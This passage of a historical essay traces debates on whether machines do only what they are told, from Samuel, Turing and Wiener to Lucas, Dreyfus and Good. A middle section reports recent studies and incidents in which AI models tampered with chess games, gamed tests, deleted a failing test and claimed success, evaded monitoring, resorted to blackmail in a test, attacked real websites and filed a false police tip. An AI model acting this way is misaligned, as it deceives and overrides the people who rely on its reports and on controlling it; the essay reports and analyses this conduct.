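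Samuel did tell the program one thing himself, that it was good to have more pieces than the opponent. If he had changed the sign of the term for this advantage from plus to minus, the program would have tried to lose its pieces. By his own account, it would have learned to play a better and better game of "give-away" checkers.

### Three claims in one slogan

The slogan that a machine does only what it is told can mean that every step it takes follows from its program, that its makers can foresee what it will do, or that it does what they want. Samuel argued mainly that a machine's steps follow from its program, but people who found the slogan comforting were usually relying on the idea that a machine does what its makers want.

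The claim about steps is true of the checkers program, whose final weights followed from its starting weights, the games it played and Samuel's rule for changing them. The claim is also true of other digital computers, if one ignores faults and allows for random numbers and outside input. But it offers no protection, because it would have been equally true of the program with the minus sign.

Alan Turing had already attacked the claim about foresight. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", a 1950 paper in the philosophical journal *Mind*, he answered Lovelace that machines took him by surprise "with great frequency". He admitted that this was largely because he was careless in calculating what they would do. But he thought that people who denied machines could surprise anyone wrongly assumed that a person who accepts a fact sees all its consequences at once. A person can learn the rules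 of chess, for example, without seeing everything that follows from them.

Turing also asked how anyone could be certain that his own original work was not just the growth of a seed planted in him by teaching. If originality requires that nothing came from outside, people may not have it either. (Whether machines have since made discoveries of their own bears on how far they can match the human mind.)

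Even if a more careful man than Turing would not have been surprised, as a critic could reply, care would not have been enough for Samuel, whose only practical way to find out what his program would do was to run it. In principle he could have worked out its next move with pencil and paper. But the IBM 704 could carry out up to forty thousand instructions a second, and he usually gave it about thirty seconds a move, which makes over a million instructions. At ten seconds per instruction, working out one move by hand would have taken him more than four months without sleep.

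There is also a limit in principle to what programmers can foresee. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. Programmers can still be certain of some things. Samuel could be sure that his program would never make an illegal move, because it chose only from a list of legal ones. Makers can foresee the limits they build in, but they may foresee very little of what the program does within them. In 1963 Wiener granted that the designer had built in the machine's unexpected intelligence "in one sense", but he pointed out that if Samuel had foreseen all its new habits, he should have been able to beat it easily.

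The claim that a machine does what its makers want fails even for simple programs. Samuel did not want his checkers program to move two kings about aimlessly, but it did so because of what he had told it. His reply to Wiener does not answer this, because a machine can act on a person's intention, by rules that a person wrote, and still produce a result that the person did not want.

Samuel never accepted that there was much to worry about. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. Samuel thought that people who shared them blamed the computer for man's failings. He much preferred an earlier paper in which Wiener said that machines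 were dangerous only as an embodiment of "our own stupidities and shortcomings".

By 1981 Samuel had some evidence on his side. Computers had spread through business and science for two decades without a disaster like those Wiener described, and Samuel noted that automatic factories had been slow to arrive. But the two men disagreed less than he supposed. Wiener's bottle manufacturer and his general with the war game also show human stupidity, because they ask for the wrong thing. It may be fair to blame them, but blame would not prevent the harm to the general's country.

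### From written programs to trained models

In his 1959 paper, Samuel distinguished his method from what he called the neural-net approach, in which the experimenter starts with a randomly connected network and uses rewards and punishments to induce behaviour in it. He expected this approach to lead eventually to general-purpose learning machines. But his own method was far more efficient at the time, and he thought practical neural nets, which today's AI models use, were a long way off.

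A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which start out random. In the first stage of training, a computer feeds the model a passage of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The computer works out how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts it slightly to make the actual next word more probable. It repeats this over trillions of words. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a faulty program. An automatic test or another model scores each attempt, and training makes whatever the model did in the high-scoring attempts more likely.

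Engineers write the training program and choose the texts, tasks and scores, but they don't write rules for how the model should repair software. Samuel could print out his 16 weights and see how much an extra piece counted. A modern developer can look up any of a model's billions of weights, but can tell almost nothing from a single one about what the model will do.

The scores now serve the same purpose as Samuel's plus sign. If a model is asked to repair a program and the test checks only a few cases, the model can pass by fixing the program or by producing the right answers for those cases alone. Training strengthens both behaviors. The model may then become reward-seeking, pursuing whatever earns a high score instead of what its makers or users wanted.

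Training has also changed what it means to tell a machine something. Samuel's instructions were lines of a program, and nothing the IBM 704 learned could make it skip one. When a user tells a language model not to open a file, the instruction is a sentence that the model processes with the rest of its input. Training makes the model likely to comply, but nothing in the program guarantees that it will. So a model can do exactly what its program specifies and still disobey the person using it.

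Some behaviour comes from the texts a model is trained on. In one of Anthropic's tests, its model Claude resorted to blackmail, though nobody at the company had written a rule in favour of it. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company traced this to internet writing that portrays AI as evil and bent on preserving itself, and that newer models no longer behave this way. Whether such behaviour amounts to a motive is a separate question.

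### Orders that models follow too literally

Chess provides a modern counterpart to Samuel's experiment. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a study in which Palisade Research told models to win a game against Stockfish, a chess engine far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game in 88 per cent of its runs and never won fairly. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried to tamper in 36 per cent of 123 runs. Samuel's program could not have cheated, because it could only choose legal moves. The newer models could use a computer more or less freely, and the instruction to win did not rule out everything the researchers would have objected to.

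In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested 20,111 agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, in 17 experiments. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent of the agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate get away with cheating, 94 per cent cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34 per cent went on to cheat. The agents arguably did what the instructions literally asked for, which is the same problem Wiener described in his example of the bottle factory.

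Sometimes a model follows its instructions and the people who gave them are at fault. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked real computer systems during security tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the open internet. One model attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Samuel could fairly have called this a human failing, but the attacks were still real, although the people who ordered them had thought they were harmless.

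### Models that act against instructions

In other cases, models have done what the rules forbade. The British government's AI Security Institute counted a model as cheating if it went outside the limits of a task or took an action that the rules explicitly prohibited. None of the prompts encouraged cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models cheated in these security tests. When the testers later asked about it, the models described their behavior as wrong less than half the time.

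Clearer orders reduced cheating but did not end it in *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), which tested 22 models on 23 security tasks. With no warning, the models cheated in 33.0 per cent of runs. Under the strictest warning, when they were given a list of forbidden behaviour and told that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating.

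Clear orders therefore remove about three-quarters of the cheating, but that is still far from obedience. Kouremetis also found that four models cheated more after a warning. This may be chance, because each combination of model, task and prompt was run only once, for 1,518 runs in total, and a difference of one or two runs would be enough to produce the increase.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, compares 20 models on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios, and cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent told to free space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

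OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The seven lowest rates all belonged to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This range suggests that developers can do a great deal about cheating, which gives some support to Samuel's view that people are responsible. But developers do not seem able to set the rate they want. Google probably wanted neither the 8.0 per cent rate of its Gemini 4 Neon nor the 18.6 per cent rate of its Gemini 4 Hydrogen, and Gray Swan dates its reports on the two models only six days apart.

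Most of these results come from artificial tasks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes things that Claude did to real websites, some of which belonged to federal, state and local government agencies in the United States. It sorts them into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
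- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data;
- getting around the limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

In one of the cases reported in IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a police department a tip about a homicide. It claimed to recall someone near the scene who matched the description. Nobody had asked for a false witness statement, and a language model cannot have seen anyone. Anthropic said the cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the security incidents it had reported earlier, but it still briefed the White House and restricted some kinds of internet access during testing. A list of such incidents shows that models sometimes do things nobody asked for, but not how often.

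Zhang's team at Transluce, a research organisation, examined 8,600 real sessions in which agents wrote software (Zhang 2026, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*). In about 2 per cent of the sessions an agent evaded monitoring in a severe way, and in about 2 per cent an agent seriously misrepresented its success. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then said it had converted the tests.

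These rates are far below most of the test results, and the kind of misbehaviour counted may not fully explain the difference. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six behaved worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its behaviour substantially, and giving it a false purpose made its behaviour worse. Apparently, models often guess a test's purpose wrongly.

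Hsu and Arnesen work at OpenAI, which has an interest in finding that its agents behave better outside the laboratory, but Zhang's figures fit their result. High rates of cheating in tests therefore probably overstate how often users encounter it. At Zhang's rates, a company running ten thousand coding sessions a day would still have about two hundred severe cases of each kind daily.

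## The objection that no machine can match the human mind

The models in these tests attempt work that no computer of 1960 could have begun, and they sometimes cheat at it. Many of the people who dismissed the fear that machines would replace humanity in the 1950s and 1960s did not expect such machines to exist. If they were right, the argument for replacement fails, because it first requires that such machines exist.

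Some observers argued from principle that a mind has something no machine could have, however large or well designed. Others made the practical argument that such a machine would cost too much or be too hard to program. A sound argument from principle holds permanently, but a practical one needs to be rechecked because it may hold for decades and then fail.

### Jefferson's sonnet

In 1949 the Manchester neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson gave a lecture called "The Mind of Mechanical Man". He would not agree that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. He thought no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused. In a 1960 postscript, quoted in Garrison, Morton and Norman's *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works*, he called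 the lecture "a protest against jumping to conclusions".

Jefferson asked for both a good sonnet and the right feelings behind it. Turing separated the two in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. Turing imagined the interrogator asking the author of a sonnet why it says "a summer's day" and not "a spring day". The author answers that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. The interrogator then suggests "a winter's day", and the author replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Turing thought that if a machine could keep answering like this, Jefferson would stop dismissing its answers as an easy contrivance. A critic who still insisted that only the machine could know whether it was thinking would also have to doubt that other people think.

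That last step is too quick, because people have better grounds than good conversation for crediting each other with feelings. They have similar bodies and brains and wince at similar things. *Can machines think*, an early reply to Turing in the journal *Philosophy*, pointed out that if a machine produced the sentence "I feel toothache", we would not take it as we take a person's complaint, and might suppose there was a gramophone record inside. Turing's follow-up questions rule out the gramophone record, but they do not show that the machine feels pain.

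So Jefferson's point about feeling still holds, but it gives much less reason to think humanity's position is safe than his point about creation does. An engineer replaced by a machine loses her place whether or not the machine feels anything.

The two men also argued face to face at a Manchester seminar in October 1949. Jefferson allowed that breathing was mechanical but would not say the same of the mind. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi added that one can specify a machine completely, but not a mind. The notes of the discussion, *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, record Turing's answer that the mind seems unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. He said it would be impossible to discover the program of even quite a simple machine from outside. Language models support his answer, since their developers cannot write down the rules by which they answer a question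 either.

Mortimer Taube, an American information scientist, made a more technical case in *Computers and Common Sense: The Myth of Thinking Machines* (1961). He argued that a computer manipulates marks by formal rules, whereas language depends on meaning, which has no such rules. He concluded that a computer could not translate properly. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had given a good example the year before with the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story about a child who finds his toy box. A translator has to know that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a fountain pen.

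Taube's argument depends on the premise that a machine can deal with meaning only if somebody first writes the rules for it. Language models are trained without such rules. Nobody gives the model a rule about the sizes of boxes and pens, but it has processed so much text about both that it usually picks the right word. One can still make Jefferson's kind of objection, that the model doesn't know what a box is, but that doesn't make the translation wrong.

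### Lucas and Gödel's theorem

The most ambitious argument from principle came from the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) argued that a theorem the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931 proves that minds are not machines.

1. Any machine that follows definite rules corresponds to a formal system, which is a set of starting assumptions with rules for drawing conclusions from them. Whatever the machine can assert is a theorem of that system.
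2. If the system is consistent and covers simple arithmetic, one can construct a sentence in it, G, which amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence".
3. The system cannot prove G. If it did, G would be false, and the system would be inconsistent after all.
4. Since G says only that the system cannot prove it, G is true. A person can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, but the machine cannot assert it.
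5. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the person's mind is not that machine. The same reasoning works against any other machine.

Adding G to the machine's assumptions produces a different machine with a new G. The mathematician Max Newman had suggested at the Manchester seminar that a machine could construct these sentences itself, because people construct them by a definite rule. Lucas replied that a machine with this rule built in is still a particular machine, with its own G. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, he later described his argument as "a schema for constructing a disproof" of any machine an opponent might name.

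The standard reply challenges step four. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* the system is consistent, then G is true. A machine can prove that conditional as well as a person can. To outdo the machine, the person has to know that the system is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. A complete formal model of Lucas's mind would be so complicated that Lucas could hardly tell by looking whether it contained a contradiction.

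People can be mistaken about whether a system is consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic and was sure it was consistent, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 with a contradiction. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own G, which is true only if the system cannot prove it. Anyone who had applied Lucas's method to Frege's system in 1901 would therefore have concluded that G was true when it was false.

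Lucas knew about this objection because the philosopher Hilary Putnam had suggested to him that people might be machines, but inconsistent ones. Lucas answered that people contradict themselves by mistake, not as a policy, and withdraw one of the two claims when they notice. An inconsistent system would assert anything, and sane people do not. He also thought that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all. That may be a good reason to assume it, but assuming that we are consistent is not the same as seeing that we are, and one could program a machine to make the same assumption. Machines can also withdraw claims. Turing had told the Manchester seminar that a machine which reached a contradiction could go back and look for what had led to it. When Jefferson asked whether human beings did that kind of thing, Turing said that mathematicians did.

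Even if Lucas was right, his conclusion would be little comfort to anyone worried about being replaced. He granted that machines could outdo people at nearly everything and called the question they couldn't answer "niggling". Turing had already remarked that a person could triumph in this way over only one machine at a time. Lucas replied that he was asking whether minds and machines were the same, not which was superior. But machines don't have to be the same as minds to do people's work. Lucas also accepted that a sufficiently complicated machine might begin to have a mind of its own. He would then have said that it was no longer a machine "within the meaning of the act", but it could still take people's jobs.

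### The wish to disbelieve

Turing suspected that many objections to thinking machines appealed to people for reasons other than logic. One, which he called "heads in the sand", held that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so "let us hope and believe that they cannot do so". He wrote that people like to believe humanity is necessarily superior because then there is no danger of man "losing his commanding position". He expected this feeling to be strongest among intellectuals, who value thinking most. He thought the argument too insubstantial to need refuting and recommended consolation instead, perhaps in the transmigration of souls.

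This may well explain why some people held their view, but it doesn't show whether they were right, and it applies equally to the enthusiasts. I. J. Good opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by stating that man's survival depends on building such a machine early. Anyone who believed that had a strong motive to believe that someone could build it.

Turing also thought that people who said a machine would never be kind or resourceful, or enjoy strawberries and cream, were generalizing from the machines they knew. They had seen thousands, each ugly and built for one small job, and concluded that all machines must be like that. He compared this to the way most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

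Paul Armer, head of the computing department at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, reviewed the arguments against machine intelligence in his 1960 paper *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines*. He proposed treating intelligence as a continuum with many dimensions instead of asking whether machines can think. On that view, a computer of 1960 was far ahead of people at arithmetic and far behind them at reading. A sceptic would therefore have to identify a point on the continuum that machines cannot pass and explain why, rather than just find something they do badly.

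### What it would cost to copy a brain

Clarke had ridiculed the claim that an electronic brain would fill the Empire State Building. A similar objection concerned cost. In the Fortune article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) examined the fear that computers would relegate people to "a humiliating and intolerably inferior role". He reported an estimate that copying the brain would cost more than a quintillion dollars, even at 5 cents for each cell and 1 cent for each connection.

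The article's total of a quintillion dollars is wrong. Burck gave the brain 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each. The cells would then cost $500 million and the connections $10 billion, for a total of $10.5 billion. This is about a hundred-millionth of the article's figure and less than half of what the United States spent on the Apollo moon programme. With ten thousand connections per cell, the highest number Burck mentioned, the total would be about a trillion dollars. That was more than the country's annual output at the time, but still only a millionth of the article's figure.

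Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program was by then beating him consistently, gave Burck a better reason for doubt. Nobody knew how the brain's cells were connected. Samuel thought building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. He also thought that instructing a machine to be intelligent takes "a higher order of intelligence" than the machine will end up with.

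Burck applied this to literature. A programmer who wanted a computer to write like Shakespeare would first have to decide what makes Shakespeare good and then write it down as rules. The program might be several times as long as the plays and take more talent to write than Shakespeare had. For comparison, Burck printed verses by a computer that picked words at random to fit set sentence patterns, including a poem that begins "To belch yet not to boast, that is the hug".

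This was the best practical argument of the time, and it was correct about programs that people write by hand but not about programs that learn. No one has set out the rules of Shakespeare's style in staggering detail, but a language model can write a passable sonnet because training adjusted its weights to fit many poems. Samuel should have seen this sooner than most people, since he had not known the best weights for his own program. But he had chosen its features himself, and in 1964 no program could find good features without a lot of human help.

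Burck gave the optimists plenty of space, including Marvin Minsky, who told readers to expect computers smarter than people in many ways within thirty years. Burck still judged the prospect of instructing a computer to behave like a real human "not bright", and for several decades he was right.

### Dreyfus and the ten-year-old

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for RAND, the MIT philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) surveyed what programs had achieved in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. In the first three, he found early success, then bold predictions, then very little progress. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation and had mostly learned how complicated language is. A much-praised chess program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon had lost its last official game, in October 1960, to a ten-year-old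 novice in 35 moves.

Dreyfus explained the failures he listed by comparing how programs and people play chess. A player usually has about thirty legal moves. If a program considers three moves by each side, it must examine about 730 million lines of play, and each further move by one side multiplies that number by thirty. A human player considers fewer than a hundred positions. Dreyfus quoted a player who began, "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended, the Rook", and asked how the player had noticed this. The player had clearly not checked each piece in turn. Dreyfus thought that cues from all over the board, at the edge of the player's awareness, had made one area look promising, and that the player began to count out moves only after that.

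Dreyfus called this fringe consciousness. He thought programs also lacked two other human abilities: telling what is essential in a problem from what is accidental, and tolerating ambiguity without listing every possible meaning. If people think this way, faster searching will not get a machine to human level. He compared the researchers to a man who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon. He thought real progress would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", and the brain was the only existing example.

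Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky, was furious. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) separated three claims that Dreyfus had conflated: that there is some limit to what computers can do, that the field had stagnated, and that programs had nearly reached the limit. Papert thought the existence of a limit was trivial unless somebody could say where it was, since neither computers nor people can draw a round square, for example. He denied that the field had stagnated, and reported with some pleasure that a program had easily beaten Dreyfus at chess.

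More generally, Papert objected that when one method failed, Dreyfus concluded that no method could succeed. Dreyfus also drew conclusions about all possible machines from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a computer with a million times the capacity might do. And the way thinking feels to a person doesn't show how a machine has to work to get the same result.

Later events supported parts of both men's arguments. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. It won chiefly by counting out, which Dreyfus had thought hopeless, so Papert was right that quantity matters. But counting out did not produce good translation or reliable face recognition. Those came from neural networks, which learn patterns that nobody has spelled out, something like the ability Dreyfus said was missing. In 2017 the chess program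 AlphaZero, which used such a network to decide which moves to examine, beat one of the best conventional programs while searching roughly a thousandth as many positions per second. Dreyfus was therefore largely right about the programs of 1965, but his conclusion about digital computers was wrong, because AlphaZero ran on them.

Dreyfus was even more mistaken about table tennis. According to Papert, Dreyfus argued in 1967 that a computer could not reasonably be expected to move a mechanical arm fast enough to play. In 2024, a robot arm from Google DeepMind won 13 of 29 matches against human players.

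### Machines that design machines

I. J. Good thought that machine intelligence would not stop at the human level. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he suggested that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design something larger and cheaper. Good's 1965 paper developed this into the argument about an ultraintelligent machine. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes the result as an explosion in which "each generation of machines creates more intelligent machines in turn".

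Whether there is an explosion depends on how much a better designer improves the next design. Suppose human engineers have a design ability of 100 and build a machine with an ability of 110, which then designs the next machine. If each percentage gain is half the one before, the gains are 10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on. The gains might also stay at 10 per cent, or each might be a fifth larger than the last.

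| Generation | Gains halve each time | Gains stay at 10 per cent | Gains grow by a fifth each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 116 | 121 | 123 |
| 3 | 118 | 133 | 141 |
| 5 | 121 | 161 | 200 |
| 10 | 121 | 259 | 953 |

All three cases satisfy Good's premise that a machine equal to its designers can design a better one. In the first, the machines keep improving forever but never exceed about 121. So Good's argument also needs a claim about the rate of return, but he only asserted that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion. Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the 1990s, makes this rate the main question and treats the explosion as a matter of "cognitive reinvestment".

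If a machine with an ability of 110 also works 10 per cent faster than its makers, each generation takes less time to design than the last. If the gains stay at 10 per cent and the first design takes a year, any number of generations would fit into eleven years. That is physically impossible, so something has to slow the process down.

Good considered several possible limits on what machines could achieve. Machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it probably did not. A brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, just as a business can grow too large. An editor of the 1962 volume added that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good machine would make little progress. The time needed for experiments and manufacturing is another limit. If researchers spend half the year thinking and half waiting for chips and test results, a machine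 that did all the thinking instantly would only double the speed of research.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

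The feedback Good described has therefore begun, with people still taking part in it. One doubling is not enough to tell which column of the table matches the world, but a series of such estimates would be enough if the pace kept rising or levelled off.

### Late forecasts and fallen limits

The optimists were badly wrong about dates. Simon made the most sweeping forecast in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), where he expected that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. In 1985 no machine could drive a taxi across a city, hold a conversation or nurse a patient. Machines now drive taxis and hold conversations, but they do not nurse patients.

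| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: a computer often passes for human in five minutes of questions | about 2000 | 2025 |
| Simon, 1957: a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon, 1957: a computer discovers and proves an important theorem | 1967 | 1996 or 2026 |
| Good, 1962: machines bring an explosion in science | 1978 | not by 1978 |
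| Simon, 1965: machines can do any human work | 1985 | not by December 2026 |

Turing's target was for an average interrogator to identify the machine correctly no more than 70 per cent of the time. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, found that people who questioned GPT-4.5 and a human for five minutes took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. Turing expected about a billion binary digits of storage (125 megabytes) to be enough, but large language models need thousands of times more. When a program first proved an important theorem depends on what counts as important. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that people had failed to solve for sixty years, but few non-specialists had heard of it.

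Nobody could say that of the results of autumn 2026. In September, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours and solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In October, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settled two other central conjectures of analysis. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.

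Theoretical computer science changed as quickly. The Fourier transform breaks a signal into its frequencies, and the standard fast method for *n* data points takes a number of steps proportional to *n* log *n*. In November OpenAI proved that, in the standard linear-circuit model, about *n* times the square root of log *n* steps are enough and no method can do better, as Andreas Maier explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (December 2026). Also in November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, which people had sought for decades. Scott Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three checked, simplified and clarified the work.

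These results refute Samuel's claim that the instructor must have a higher order of intelligence than the machine, because nobody could have told the machine how to find proofs that nobody knew. They also come close to passing a test from 1949, when Newman said the interesting question was whether a machine could have produced Gödel's original paper, which seemed to need a new combination of ideas. Although most of the recent proofs answer questions that people had posed, Gödel's proof did too.

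It is harder to say how much of the originality belongs to the machines. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted its method for Navier–Stokes after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. But mathematicians also borrow approaches from each other, and they still have to find the proof.

Mathematics also suits machines unusually well. A computer can check a proof, so a model in training can make many attempts and get a reliable score for each. There is no such check on whether a nurse has reassured a frightened patient or a judge has passed a fair sentence. Even in mathematics, some famous problems remain unsolved. P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, was still open in early December. But sceptics of the 1960s had usually said machines would fail at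 simple things, such as playing a decent game of chess or producing a readable translation, and none of the limits they named for this kind of intellectual work has held.

### What a proof shows about consciousness

Jefferson would not have been impressed by a machine that solved the Navier–Stokes problem unless it felt pleased at solving it, and we cannot tell that from the proof. Pocket calculators have long been better than people at arithmetic, and nobody took that as a sign of an inner life. The new results are far more difficult, but that doesn't show that the machine feels anything either.

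Asking a language model whether it feels pain does not help much, because it learns from enormous amounts of text in which people describe their toothaches and can describe one convincingly whether or not it feels anything. The same difficulty prevents anyone from concluding that it feels nothing. *Can machines think* borrowed from John Locke the example of a parrot that argued like a man, but the parrot at least had a body that could hurt. Good thought that machines might feel pleasure and pain, and their success or failure at proving theorems would not settle whether they do. Turing accepted that consciousness was mysterious, but he did not think anyone had to solve that mystery before finding out what machines could do.

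The mathematics of 2026 therefore supports the first of the four steps, which requires only that machines can do the work. Clarke's claim that humanity's end would be no loss requires that the machines be conscious, which the mathematics does not support.

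## The objection that machines have no wish to rule

A machine could solve the Navier–Stokes problem without caring what happens to it the next day. In the 1960s and 1970s, several people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence still dismissed the idea of a revolt, because they could not see what would make a machine want one. Arthur Samuel made this objection briefly when he denied that machines have a will, but the full argument starts from animals.

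Male baboons that fight their way to a higher rank usually father more young, and those with no fear of leopards father fewer. Natural selection therefore spread the desire for rank and the fear of death, and humans inherited both. Computers did not evolve this way, because engineers choose which designs to keep, and they keep the useful ones. A machine would want power only if somebody deliberately built that desire into it, which would take a lot of work and benefit nobody.

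The argument is still popular. In "Don't Fear the Terminator" (*Scientific American*, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that artificial intelligence never had to evolve and so never acquired the survival instinct that makes animals want to dominate others.

### McCarthy and Clarke on human motives

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who named artificial intelligence in the 1950s, made this argument in a letter to Donald Michie on 21 April 1972. Michie was preparing the meeting at the Villa Serbelloni where he handed out his questionnaire. McCarthy thought that programs could probably become more intelligent than people in every way, but that robots were unlikely to develop human-like goals of freedom or power. He reasoned that human motivation is complicated and that someone would have to imitate it deliberately.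 He thought it easier, and better, to write programs that tell people how to achieve their goals within stated constraints.

The objection was reasonable in 1972. A chess program tried to give checkmate because a programmer had written a rule for scoring positions, and no one had written a rule that would make it try to escape the laboratory. But the objection covers only goals that people write down, and McCarthy himself saw that a machine might get its goals another way.

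Clarke was more scornful. In "The Obsolescence of Man" he wrote that people who picture machines as enemies are projecting onto them their own aggressive instincts, inherited from the jungle. He held that more intelligent beings are more cooperative, and that if men and machines ever went to war, the men would probably have started it.

Clarke may have been right about projection, but little evidence supports his claim about cooperation. Chimpanzees are cleverer than most monkeys, and bands of them raid and kill their neighbours. Very intelligent people have planned wars. Kindness also evolved, since it helped animals that raised their young and lived in groups. If machines lack hatred because they did not evolve, they presumably lack sympathy too.

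### Asimov's laws and how they fail

Isaac Asimov, an American biochemist and science-fiction writer, gave the fear a name, the Frankenstein complex. He was tired of stories in which a scientist builds a robot and it turns on him. According to Barthelmess and Furbach (2014), in *Do we need Asimov's Laws?*, this is why he introduced the Three Laws of Robotics, which appeared in his 1942 story "Runaround". In Asimov's fiction, the manufacturer builds them into every robot's brain:

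1. A robot may not harm a person, or let a person come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey people's orders, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless this conflicts with either of the other laws.

Barthelmess and Furbach think that real robots do not need Asimov's Three Laws, and note that modern cars brake for obstacles although nobody programmed the laws into them. They trace the fear of robots to religious stories about people punished for acting like God, such as the builders of the Tower of Babel, and to the misery of the Industrial Revolution, when English workers smashed weaving machines. Japan had neither influence and made a hero of Astro Boy, a good robot. A study they cite found no difference in attitudes to robots between Japanese and American university staff, though they suspect the staff were too highly educated to be typical.

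The history of a fear does not show whether it is justified. Cars brake for obstacles because their makers wanted safe cars. Barthelmess and Furbach concede that other makers want something else, since armies buy drones to harm people, which Asimov's First Law forbids robots to do.

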